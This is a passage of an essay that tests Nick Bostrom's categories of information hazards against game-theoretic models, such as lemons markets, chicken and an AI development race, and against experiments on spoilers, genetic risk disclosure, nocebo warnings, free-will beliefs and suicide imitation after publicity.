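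In "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld consider whether a rational person would ever pay not to see free data. Some of the exceptions they discuss depend on the mathematics of infinite sets. In a standard example, two numbers are drawn from all the positive whole numbers, with no number favored. Before looking, a gambler thinks either number is equally likely to be the larger. Once she sees one of them, whatever it is, she becomes certain that the other is larger, because only finitely many numbers lie below the one she saw and infinitely many lie above it. She knows in advance that looking will lead her to accept bets she now considers bad, so she would pay not to look. This can happen only if her probabilities break the usual rule for adding up infinitely many cases, so the example has little bearing on ordinary choices.

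Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) described a more familiar mechanism in "Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device". In their model, people give too much weight to the present, and know it. A man, for example, may be tempted to smoke tomorrow. The pleasure is worth 4, and the later harm to his health is either 6 or 14, with equal probability. Today he thinks smoking is a bad idea in either case. Tomorrow he will count the pleasure in full but only half of the later harm. If he remains ignorant, he will expect a harm of 10, count it as 5, and abstain. If he learns that the harm is only 6, he will count it as 3 and smoke, for a net loss of 2 by today's reckoning. If he learns that it is 14, he will abstain, as he would have done anyway, so the information can only make him worse off. This is a commitment hazard involving only one person, which Bostrom also allows for.

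The result depends on the numbers. If the possible costs were 2 and 18, smoking would be worthwhile in the mild case even as judged today, and the information would help. So the model can't justify a general policy of exaggerating risks or withholding reassuring evidence.

### Markets and insurance

Information can cause harm when several people deal with each other, even if all of them reason perfectly. Bostrom's information asymmetry hazard comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, some of which are "lemons". Suppose half the cars are good, worth 10 to their owners and 12 to buyers, and the other half are lemons, worth 4 to their owners and 5 to buyers. If nobody can tell which is which, an average car is worth 7 to its owner and 8.5 to a buyer, so every car is sold, with an average gain of 1.5.

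Suppose now that only the owners find out whether their cars are good. Buyers will offer at most 8.5 for a car picked at random, and nobody with a good car will accept that. Buyers realize that the cars still on sale must be lemons, so they won't pay more than 5. Only the lemons are sold, and the average gain over all cars falls to 0.5. Owners of good cars have learned something true and useful about their cars and can no longer sell them. But if buyers can inspect the cars too, every car sells again and the average gain returns to 1.5. The harm arises because only one side has the information, so either more disclosure or less can repair it.

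Bostrom describes a similar process in health insurance. Suppose customers learn a lot about their future health from genetic tests, but privacy law keeps the results from insurers. People at high risk buy more cover, insurers raise premiums, healthier customers leave, and premiums rise again. In the extreme case, the market collapses. Bostrom calls that outcome unrealistic for genetic tests because so much of a person's health depends on other causes and on chance.

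A person may even gain from being known to be uninformed. *The value of ignorance* analyzes a case where one party, before agreeing to a contract, can gather private information about something that affects the payoffs. With two possible states, the chance that this party has remained ignorant gives them a strategic advantage, so in equilibrium they never become perfectly informed, even if information is free.

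Markets can also fail when everybody learns the same fact at once. Bostrom calls this an unveiling hazard, and economists usually call it the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose that Ann will have 100 if it rains and nothing if it is sunny, while Bob will have 100 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. Rain and sun are equally likely, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive. If they do nothing, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so their expected utility is 5. If they agree to split the 100 equally whatever the weather, each is certain to receive 50, which gives a utility of about 7.07.

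If a perfectly reliable forecast comes out before they sign, they won't make the agreement. The lucky one has no reason to give up 50, and the unlucky one has nothing to offer in return. If they know such a forecast is coming, each expects 5 again. Both would vote to suppress it, although neither is irrational and neither would know more than the other. Once they know the weather, one of them is glad that the deal fell through. The same forecast does no harm if it comes out after they have signed.

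Either of them would still like to have the forecast in secret. Ann could decline to share when she knew it would rain and agree when she knew it would be sunny. She would then expect about 8.54, and an unsuspecting Bob would expect 3.54. Hirshleifer's broader point was that people may spend real resources to learn things early even when the knowledge only moves wealth from one person to another. If Bob suspects that Ann has the forecast, he will infer from her willingness to sign that it will be sunny and refuse, which brings back Akerlof's problem.

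Bostrom explains the value of insurance partly through redistributive justice, since the fortunate subsidize the unfortunate. He thinks that if insurance served only to reduce uncertainty, information would do no harm, because the information would remove both the need for insurance and the possibility of it. Hirshleifer's example doesn't depend on a view about justice. Ann and Bob are selfish, and the information makes them worse off because learning of a misfortune in advance doesn't compensate anyone for it.

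Bostrom extends the idea to politics. Wealthy people might support a welfare state less if they knew for certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever need it. People might also support free speech less if they knew they would never be censored. Both conjectures are plausible, but they assume that people vote mainly out of self-interest.

### Commitments, threats and repeated dealings

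Unlike the weather that Good's farmer faces, a human opponent responds to what she knows. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, made this kind of interaction central to the study of bargaining, where a person can often gain by giving up options, as long as the other side can see that they are gone.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who has himself blindfolded. He can no longer tell when to swerve, so his opponent, who would rather lose than crash, has to swerve. If he could see the road, his threat to keep driving straight would be less believable.

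Seeing what the other driver has done can also hurt. Suppose a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, in which each swerves half the time and gets 1.5 on average. But if one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees him do it, she will swerve and get 1, while he gets 3. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses games like this, in which moving first is an advantage, as its opening example of information that hurts the person who gets it.

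Blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat, so someone who never opens the blackmailer's letter is safe from it. The online thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk has a related structure. When a state threatens a nuclear attack outright, the threat is hardly believable because the attack would do so much harm to the state itself. Schelling suggested that a government could instead threaten to do something that might get out of hand, such as starting a conventional skirmish. This works only while nobody knows how the crisis would end. If it became clear that the leaders would back down in time, the threat would lose its force.

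Bostrom adds in a footnote that the threat can weaken even if only the government making it has learned how it would behave, provided the other side knows that it has learned this. A government that knew a crisis would end in nuclear war would hesitate to start the crisis, so its willingness to make the threat suggests that the crisis would end peacefully, and the threat then persuades nobody. That is bad for the government making it, though people elsewhere might be safer if such threats stopped working.

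Knowing how long a relationship will last can also ruin it. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a 90 percent chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. Each player can cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. If both follow this rule, each gets 30 on average. A player who instead defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 14 on average, so cooperation is stable.

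If both players know the exact number of rounds before they start, both defect in the last round, because nobody can reward or punish them later. Since they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Each now expects 10 instead of 30. The argument requires both players to be sure of each other's reasoning at every step. A player who thinks her partner may be someone who returns favors has good reason to cooperate until near the end, so cooperation is much less certain to collapse among real people than in the model.

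### A card game in which knowledge costs both players

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, describe a game from Bassan, Gossner and colleagues' *Positive value of information in games* (2003) in which informing the players makes both poorer. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses its color aloud, and then the other guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colors, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

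When neither player knows the color, the second does best to contradict the first, because an even chance of 6 is worth 3 and agreeing is worth only 2. Both players then expect 3. When both know the color, they both name it and get 2 each.

| Who knows the color | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only the first, and the second is aware of it | 2 | 2 |
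| Only the first, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 4 |

If only the first player knows the color and the second player knows that he does, she will copy him and both will get $2. Lying doesn't help him, because he still gets $2 if she copies the lie and nothing if she contradicts it. If he learns the color secretly, she will contradict him as usual and he will get $6 every time. Secret knowledge therefore gives him his best outcome (the second row from the bottom), while openly having the same knowledge costs him a dollar.

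In 1991, Abraham Neyman drew the general lesson that a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know that he was receiving it, as summarized in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003). Staying ignorant may not protect him, either. If the second player thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the first has peeked at the card, she does at least as well by copying him. The first player can then lose a dollar because he can't prove that he hasn't looked.

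People outside a game can exploit this. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", an outsider who has information that matters to the players and can manipulate the game by passing it on. In the card game, a maven who knew the color could, without lying, ask each player for up to a dollar to keep quiet.

### Following the car in front

Information can also do damage by leading people to act against what they know, so that those who come after them can't learn from it. In Bostrom's example, hundreds of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a vague memory of the way that is right two times in three. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers that the festival is to the left, but he trusts the two cars more than his own memory and turns right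 as well. Everyone behind him reasons the same way. Economists call this an information cascade.

There is a one-in-nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two drivers are both wrong, and so every car goes the wrong way. Bostrom supposes that the festival is then canceled. In thick fog, where nobody can see the car in front, about two-thirds of the fans would almost certainly arrive. The festival would start, and the others would hear the music and find their way.

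The risk of a lasting mistake is higher than one in nine, because a herd can also form later. Bostrom doesn't calculate the full risk, but we can. Assume that a driver who faces a tie follows her own memory. The first two drivers are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. A split cancels out, leaving the next two drivers in the same position as the first two. Eventually a pair agrees, and the odds are four to one that it is right, so a wrong herd forms with probability 1/5. If drivers instead broke ties by following the car in front, the whole line would copy the first driver and go wrong one time in three.

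Each driver still gains from seeing the cars ahead. Someone far back in the line turns the right way 80 percent of the time in clear weather, compared with 67 percent in fog. But in clear weather the drivers at the back are all right or all wrong together, and a festival can still go ahead after many scattered mistakes but not after one that everybody makes. A driver who follows the herd also stops revealing what she remembers, which does her no harm but deprives the drivers behind her of evidence.

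Giving the drivers more information would solve this problem, as would giving them less. If they could call out what they remembered, instead of only showing which way they turned, a few dozen honest reports would usually be enough to identify the correct turn. Bostrom mentions suggestions that cascades help explain fads in finance, politics and medical practice. Testing such a suggestion would require separating cascades from cases where people make the same choice because they have the same evidence.

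### A race to build a dangerous technology

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. The paper compares races in which teams know nobody's capability, even their own, with races in which they know only their own or everyone's.

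In the simplest case, there are two teams, and each cares only about winning safely itself. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety in equilibrium, and there is no risk of disaster. Cutting corners would raise a team's chance of winning, but not by enough to offset the greater chance that its victory would end in catastrophe.

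If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that level. A weak team knows it can win only by taking risks. The stronger team usually wins, but it has also cut its precautions in case its rival is close behind, and the average chance of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all its precautions because it has nothing to lose, and the stronger team takes only as many as its lead allows. A team with a lead of one or more stays fully safe, but close races are common and dangerous, and the average chance of disaster rises to 5/12.

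So knowledge of a rival's progress can raise the danger for everyone, including people who aren't in the race. The size of the increase depends on the values chosen. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the three probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3, so learning about the rival adds no danger beyond that from learning about oneself. The model also doesn't let teams negotiate, merge or check each other's precautions, which information might make possible. An agreement to slow down, for example, would probably require teams to know a good deal about one another. The model alone therefore doesn't show that AI developers should hide their progress.

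### How far the exceptions extend

Good's result still holds in some games. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, receiving more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend results of this kind to games with infinitely many possible signals and actions. They also point out that more information does no harm in team problems, where everyone has the same goal.

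Information therefore hurts the people who receive it only when their interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The drivers in chicken both want to avoid a crash, and the card players both gain from naming different colors. In a purely hostile contest, a player should worry about what his enemy learns (Bostrom's enemy hazard) but never about what he learns himself. Real wars are rarely purely hostile, since both sides usually want to limit the destruction.

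Bassan and colleagues identify a wider class of games in which every player benefits from more information. Roughly, these are games in which one combination of payoffs is best for every player, so better information helps them reach it and gives nobody a reason to deviate.

Other results point in the opposite direction. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) considers someone who can gather facts for free before taking advice from an informed party with its own interests. Even when she has just two possible actions, the facts don't always leave her better off. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that generically every game can have negative marginal value of information, unless there are limits on how the game may change. "Generically" means that exceptions are rare among all possible games, and the theorem concerns small changes to a game's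 parameters. It shows that some change that adds information would leave a player worse off, but it doesn't show that the changes people actually meet tend to do so.

These models prove that rational people can lose by learning the truth, and they identify conditions to look for in a suspected case, such as an unsigned insurance contract, an opponent who knows what one knows, or a future self with different priorities. None of the models estimates how often these conditions occur in practice. Finding that out, and how much people lose, requires observation.

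## Experiments on people who learn unwelcome truths

Some of Bostrom's hazards harm the person who learns the information. These are the easiest to study, because a researcher can give information to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. The comparison tests his claim only if the information is true and the groups are otherwise alike. Several of the best-known studies fail one of these conditions.

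### Spoiled stories

Bostrom defines a spoiler hazard as the risk that early disclosure will destroy fun that depends on ignorance and suspense. When work made his father miss an important football match, his father would sometimes avoid the news all day and plan to watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist hinting at who had won.

Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011), in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, tested the effect of spoilers on 819 students at the University of California, San Diego. They used twelve short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov, and for each they wrote a paragraph that gave away the ending as if by accident. Every student read one story with the paragraph placed before it, one with the paragraph as its opening, and one without the paragraph. The students rated each story from 1 to 10,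 and the researchers compared ratings across versions of the same story.

Readers preferred the spoiled version in all three genres:

| Type of story | Spoiled | Unspoiled | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 6.20 | 5.79 | 0.18 |
| Mystery | 7.29 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| Literary | 5.50 | 5.03 | 0.22 |

The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Even the largest of these effects is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of a spoiled mystery will rate it higher than a random reader of the unspoiled version would about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if spoilers made no difference.

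The spoiler paragraph had no effect on ratings when it was the opening of the story. This is some evidence against the idea that spoilers help by making a plot easier to follow, since the reader learns the ending either way. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers expect another revelation at the end when the first is part of the story, but assume that a separate note gives away the whole ending. They add that people might keep avoiding harmless spoilers because nobody can compare a spoiled and an unspoiled first reading of the same story.

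People may feel suspense even when they know the outcome. Spiegel, in *On the Origins of Spoilers*, gives the example of *Touching the Void*, a film about mountaineers whom the audience knows to be alive. He favors the theory that people feel suspense when they badly want to affect an outcome and can't. He accepts that murder mysteries do depend on the audience not knowing, so it is odd that mysteries gained the most from spoilers in the San Diego experiments.

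Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum published a contrary result in 2015. They had expected to confirm that readers enjoy spoiled stories more. Their 412 students each read two very short stories, one after a preview that revealed the ending and one after a preview that didn't, and answered twelve questions, instead of one, about each story. The students rated the unspoiled stories as more enjoyable overall, more suspenseful and more moving, with reported effect sizes of 0.15 to 0.23. The experiment used only three stories, and in a pretest other students had rated the revealing previews as only moderate spoilers.

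Two fairly large experiments on spoilers found small effects in opposite directions. They differed in their stories, spoilers and questions, any of which might explain the disagreement. More recently, in *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, Levine and Raines (2025) gave 326 students three stories with surprise endings. One story came without a spoiler, one with an interpretation of its theme, and one with the main plot and the ending. Neither kind of spoiler significantly affected enjoyment, and the length of the wait between the spoiler and the story made no difference.

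Studies of film and television are just as mixed. A University of Maine article, *Spoilers aren't all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*, describes the effects Johnson and Rosenbaum found in these media as small and qualified. In *Spoilers as Self-Protection*, Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe (2024) had 189 students watch a suspenseful television episode and, before the climax, choose between a review that gave away the ending and one that didn't. Students who were more worried about how the episode would affect them were more likely to choose the spoiler. The spoiler made no difference to their enjoyment or suspense, but because students chose which review to read, those who picked the spoiler may have been the ones whose experience it was least likely to harm.

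Rosenbaum reviewed this research in *Spoilers and the Narrative Experience*, a chapter in the same volume as Spiegel's. She compares the experiments without pooling their results, and finds that the effects vary with the medium, the reader's personality and what the spoiler reveals. In one experiment she describes, people expected to enjoy a short film less if they knew how it ended, but knowing the ending hardly affected their enjoyment. Other viewers, who were told about earlier events but not the ending, expected no harm but enjoyed the film less. If people predict the effects of spoilers this poorly, their dislike of spoilers is weak evidence that spoilers do much harm.

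For short stories, the average effect of spoilers is probably close to zero. Bostrom's father might still have had a real grievance. Students who read an assigned story for course credit have no prior attachment to it, so these experiments provide little evidence about spoiling a match that someone has looked forward to all day, where the result matters most.

### Bad news about one's genes

Bostrom's example of disappointment hazard is a dying mother whose only son has been killed fighting in a distant war. A letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair; otherwise she will die in peace. Bostrom contrasts this with bad news that a person is bound to hear eventually, where an early report only brings the pain forward.

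A genetic test for Alzheimer's disease is more like the letter. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of the disease in old age without making it certain. Someone who never takes the test may never learn that she carries the variant, and may die of something else before it matters.

The REVEAL study, a series of randomized trials in the United States, examined how people react to learning their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the most relevant trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, Robert Green and colleagues recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's and randomly assigned 111 to learn their genotype and 51 not to. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Carriers of the risk variant who learned their status did not differ significantly from the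 uninformed group either, although they were more distressed about the test than people who learned they were not carriers.

This is good evidence against severe distress in people like those in the trial, but a comparison group of 51 can't rule out a modest effect. The participants were also unusual. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a review, reports that the REVEAL trials excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression, and that a large share of the participants were women and most were well educated. Two later REVEAL trials turned away anyone who scored above 25 on a standard anxiety scale or above 26 on a depression scale, according to *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*. Excluding the people most likely to take the news badly was ethically sensible,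 but it means the result doesn't necessarily apply to someone who orders a test kit by mail.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review of 14 studies, includes a 2005 study by Romero and colleagues that asked 76 people how they felt after learning their genotype. A month later, 8 of the 27 carriers said they felt depressed and 6 felt worried. None of the 49 noncarriers reported either feeling, and 36 of them felt relieved. By ten months, only 4 carriers still felt depressed and 3 felt worried. The study had no comparison group of uninformed carriers and used a homemade questionnaire, so it can't show how much of the sadness came from the test. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if bad news upsets some people and the effect fades.

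The same review describes interviews with 60 people, most of whom had taken part in the first REVEAL trial. Four of the 17 carriers felt relieved, because they had feared their risk was even higher. Whether a true result disappoints someone depends partly on what she believed before, so a person with exaggerated fears can benefit from a result that would alarm someone else.

*CONNECT4 APOE*, a larger trial, randomly assigned 598 adults aged 60 to 75 to learn their genotype by telephone or by video call. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the main measures. The trial can help a clinic choose between telephone and video, but it can't show whether the news itself did harm, because both groups learned their results.

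The test can also affect other people. Carriers who learned their status were more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance. If insurers can't see the results, this could start the spiral of rising premiums that Bostrom describes for health insurance.

### When a result changes performance

Mood questionnaires may miss other harms. Tara Lineweaver and colleagues (2014) studied 144 healthy older adults, 74 of whom knew their APOE genotype before taking memory tests. Carriers who knew their status rated their memory lower, and did worse on a verbal memory test, than carriers who didn't. Noncarriers who knew rated their memory higher than those who didn't, but performed no better.

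This information was true, and a healthy carrier might look impaired on such tests partly because she knows her genotype. That should interest anyone who uses the tests to diagnose dementia. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would learn their genotype, and each group had only 25 carriers. People who already doubted their memory may have been more eager to find out. A randomized study needs to replicate the finding before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

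Bradley Turnwald and colleagues (2019) gave people randomly assigned genetic results, regardless of their actual genes. In one experiment, 116 people took a treadmill test. In another, 107 people ate a meal while the researchers measured their fullness and a gut hormone that signals it. About a week later, the researchers told participants they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene related to exercise or appetite, then repeated the test. People told they had the high-risk version of the exercise gene had less endurance and poorer gas exchange in their lungs than before. People told they had the protective version of the appetite gene felt fuller after the same meal and produced more of the hormone. For some measures, the genotype people were told they had made more difference than their actual genotype.

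This is strong evidence that a belief about one's genes can affect the body. But many participants received a false result, and Bostrom's definition covers only true information. True results plausibly have the same effect, since people presumably react the same way to a report they believe, whether or not it is true. However, someone who really has a high-risk gene may be able to use the information by training harder or seeing a doctor. An experiment with invented results can't measure whether this benefit outweighs a worse performance on the treadmill.

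### Side effects and the warning about them

A nocebo effect is harm caused by expecting harm, the reverse of the placebo effect. Drug warnings are a good test of Bostrom's idea because they are true and a doctor can give or withhold them.

Nicola Mondaini and colleagues (2007) gave finasteride, a drug that can cause sexual problems, to 120 men with enlarged prostates. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the drug might cause erectile dysfunction, loss of libido and problems with ejaculation, and that these effects were uncommon. Among the 107 men who completed the year-long study, 44 percent of the informed group reported at least one such problem, compared with 15 percent of the uninformed group.

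Both groups took the same drug, so the warning is the best explanation for the difference of 29 percentage points, but it is less clear how the warning produced it. It may have caused sexual problems through worry, led men to notice problems they would have had anyway, or made them more willing to report them. Only the first is a new physical harm, although a man who blames his medicine for an ordinary difficulty and stops taking it can also end up worse off. The trial was small and relied on the men's own reports.

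A much larger study of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, suggests the same thing. Ajay Gupta and colleagues (2017) analyzed a trial in which about 10,000 patients at first did not know whether they were taking a statin or a placebo. During this phase, both groups reported muscle problems at nearly the same rate. In a later phase, patients and their doctors decided who would take the drug, so the comparison was no longer randomized. Patients now knew what they were taking, and those on the statin reported muscle problems about 40 percent more often than those who weren't.

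### Free will and cheating

A mindset hazard is a lasting change for the worse in someone's basic attitudes. Bostrom mentions the cynicism that might come from knowing too much about human motives, Nietzsche's warning that too much history can drain people's zest for life, and the fear that scientific explanation will strip the world of mystery.

The experiments that come closest to testing this hazard concern free will. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) had 30 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read a part that said scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and half read a part on another subject. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. A supposed fault made it show the answer unless they pressed a key in time. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear more often. In a second experiment, students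 who had read statements against free will paid themselves more for answers they marked in private.

The study attracted wide attention, partly because it suggested that scientists should be careful about what they tell the public about the brain. Later studies mostly failed to reproduce its result. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology experiments, found no significant effect on cheating. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment at several laboratories with more than 600 participants, and Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) ran a separate series of replications. Neither group found convincing evidence that the passage increased cheating.

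Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments on belief in free will, many of them unpublished, in a meta-analysis. They found that reading material that argues against free will slightly weakens people's belief in it, but found no good evidence that this changes how people behave.

Even a successful replication would have been an uncertain example of an information hazard, because people dispute whether the message is true. Many philosophers hold that people can have free will even if physical causes determine everything they do, and they would say that Crick's passage misled its readers. One could still fit the case to Bostrom's definition by treating it as he treats the scripture about sea water, since it is true that Crick wrote the passage, but that fact would be almost irrelevant to the harm.

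The failures are evidence about this experiment more than about mindset hazards in general. Nietzsche's complaint concerned years of immersion in history, and reading a book extract for a few minutes hardly tests it. These studies neither support nor refute the idea that long exposure to grim facts makes people cynical.

### Danger from what one knows

Bostrom's main example of a knowing-too-much hazard is the death of Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Stalin's second wife, in 1932. She had misgivings about the party's purges and the famine, and she apparently killed herself after a quarrel with Stalin. The authorities said she died of appendicitis. According to Bostrom, the people who found her body and knew how she died were in grave danger, and a court later condemned to death two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate, in a trial supposedly about something else.

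Bostrom also cites women whose supposed knowledge of the occult or birth control may have exposed them to charges of witchcraft, the Khmer Rouge's attempt to exterminate Cambodia's educated class, and schoolchildren bullied for knowing too much. In a footnote, he concedes that events on this scale have many causes and that dangerous knowledge was at most one of them.

The examples also mix different dangers. The doctors knew a secret, but they had also refused an order, and we can't tell from the story which of these led to their deaths. The Khmer Rouge killed teachers because they belonged to a class the regime wanted to destroy, whether or not they knew anything that threatened it. Only those who found Alliluyeva's body were clearly in danger because they knew a particular fact. Researchers can't ethically create such danger in an experiment, so the evidence will have to come from history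 and witnesses' experiences. That evidence is enough to show that the hazard exists, but not how often people are harmed because of what they know rather than what they did or who they are.

### The burden of having to act

Knowledge can be unwelcome even when nobody threatens the person who has it. A manager who learns that a supplier uses forced labor must either find another supplier or live with having done nothing. This burden is easy to confuse with Bostrom's hazard, since a person facing either might say that she would rather not know.

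Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) ran an experiment in which a student could take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. When students knew both people's amounts, 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, the student still saw that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but the stranger's amounts were hidden. They might be the same as before or reversed, so that the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave the stranger $1. She could find out at no cost by clicking a button.

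In this version, 44 percent didn't click. Among students who faced the original conflict between their own interest and the stranger's, including those who hadn't looked, only 37 percent chose the equal split. The groups were small, with 19 students in the first version and 32 in the second, but later research supports the main finding. In a 2023 meta-analysis of such experiments, Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40 percent of participants avoided free information about how their choices affected others, and that the option of staying ignorant reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

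Nobody could punish these students, and their ignorance did not influence an opponent, unlike in games where strategic ignorance is an advantage. It let them take the extra dollar without having to see themselves as selfish. But it harmed the stranger, who often ended up with $1 instead of $5. The information might be said to harm the students, since they would have had to give up either a dollar or some self-respect. However, a person who declines to know for this reason is avoiding a duty, and calling the information a "hazard" makes that choice sound more respectable than it is.

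### People who would rather not know

Psychologists use the term "deliberate ignorance" for choosing not to have information that is freely available. Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked representative samples of about 1,000 adults each in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know things about their future. Between 85 and 90 percent did not want to know about coming misfortunes, such as when their partner would die. For pleasant events, such as what they would get for Christmas, between 40 and 70 percent preferred not to know. Only about 1 percent wanted to know everything they were asked about.

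These surveys asked hypothetical questions, since nobody can offer a reliable date of death. The answers show what people expect or prefer, and the research on spoilers gives reason to distrust the expectations. The carriers in the REVEAL trial coped better with their results than the surveys might suggest, but they had volunteered for a study that offered genetic testing, so they were probably among the minority who want to know.

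A person's wish not to know something can matter even if they are wrong about how knowing it would make them feel. Suppose a man is sure that learning his genotype would make him miserable, but it would actually upset him less than he fears. Telling him against his will could still be a belief-constituted value hazard, because he wanted not to know. A trial that measures anxiety can't detect that kind of harm.

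The nocebo effect has the best support of the measured harms to the knower, because the information was true, people were randomly assigned to receive it, and the difference was large. Some people feel distress after a genetic test, but among screened volunteers it is usually mild and temporary. The loss in memory performance is worrying but has not yet been tested in a randomized experiment. Spoilers have small effects and may either increase or reduce enjoyment, and the link between doubting free will and cheating did not replicate.

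The best-supported hazard is also one where withholding the information has an obvious drawback. A man who takes finasteride without being warned about sexual side effects is less likely to report them, but if the drug does cause one, he may not realize that he could stop taking it. A doctor who warns him can add that most patients have no such problems and that expecting side effects can cause them. Another trial could test whether this removes much of the harm.

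## Studies of imitation after publicity

True information can also do harm because people copy what they hear about. If Bostrom's template and role model hazards are real, publicity for an act should lead to more acts of the same kind. Researchers can't ethically publicize deaths at random, so most compare the number of deaths before and after a report. They have done this far more often for suicide than for anything else.

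### Goethe's novel and the early studies

Bostrom's example of role model hazard is the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after one is publicized. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide after an unhappy love affair. There is little evidence for Bostrom's claim that a wave of suicides among young men then swept Europe. No reliable statistics exist for the period, and searches of old newspapers have found only a few deaths that contemporaries linked to the book, along with many more articles warning of an epidemic. A novel is also an awkward example because Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so news reports make a better test.

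Bostrom adds that several studies have confirmed the effect, and cites three. One of them, a 1982 paper by the sociologist David Phillips, linked suicide stories in American soap operas to real deaths. Twenty-seven years before Bostrom cited it, Kessler and Stipp (1984) found that Phillips had taken the episode dates from newspaper summaries and got eight of the thirteen wrong, which made his comparison of deaths before and after the episodes unreliable. When they corrected the dates and counted deaths daily, they found no link.

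Phillips's work on real deaths is more persuasive. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), he named the Werther effect and reported that suicides in Britain and the United States rose immediately after newspapers publicized a suicide, using data from 1947 to 1968. The rise was larger when a story got more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story ran. The second finding is especially useful because the effects of an unrelated cause, such as bad economic news, would not usually be confined to a newspaper's circulation area. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, then used daily figures to study suicide stories on American television news. Suicides rose only after a story, and the effect probably lasted no more than ten days.

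The television findings held up less well over a longer period. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Lundie Carstensen examined 38 stories broadcast from 1973 to 1979. They counted 1,666 teenage suicides from the day of a broadcast to a week later, about 7 percent more than the expected 1,555. Two years later, *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, a reply with almost the same title, extended the period to 1984, and the association disappeared. From 1981 on, teenage suicides had fallen after such broadcasts. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989) used a more complete list of broadcasts and found no reliable association among adults at any time in those twelve years. Television coverage of suicide may have changed around 1981, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

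### How an interrupted time series works

Most later studies use a design called an interrupted time series. Researchers count suicides per day, week or month over several years. Using the data from before the report, they fit a model that accounts for the long-term trend, the seasons and any tendency for one high month to follow another. They then project the model forward to estimate how many deaths would have occurred without the report. Dividing the observed number by this estimate gives a rate ratio. If the model predicts 100 deaths and 113 occur, the ratio is 1.13.

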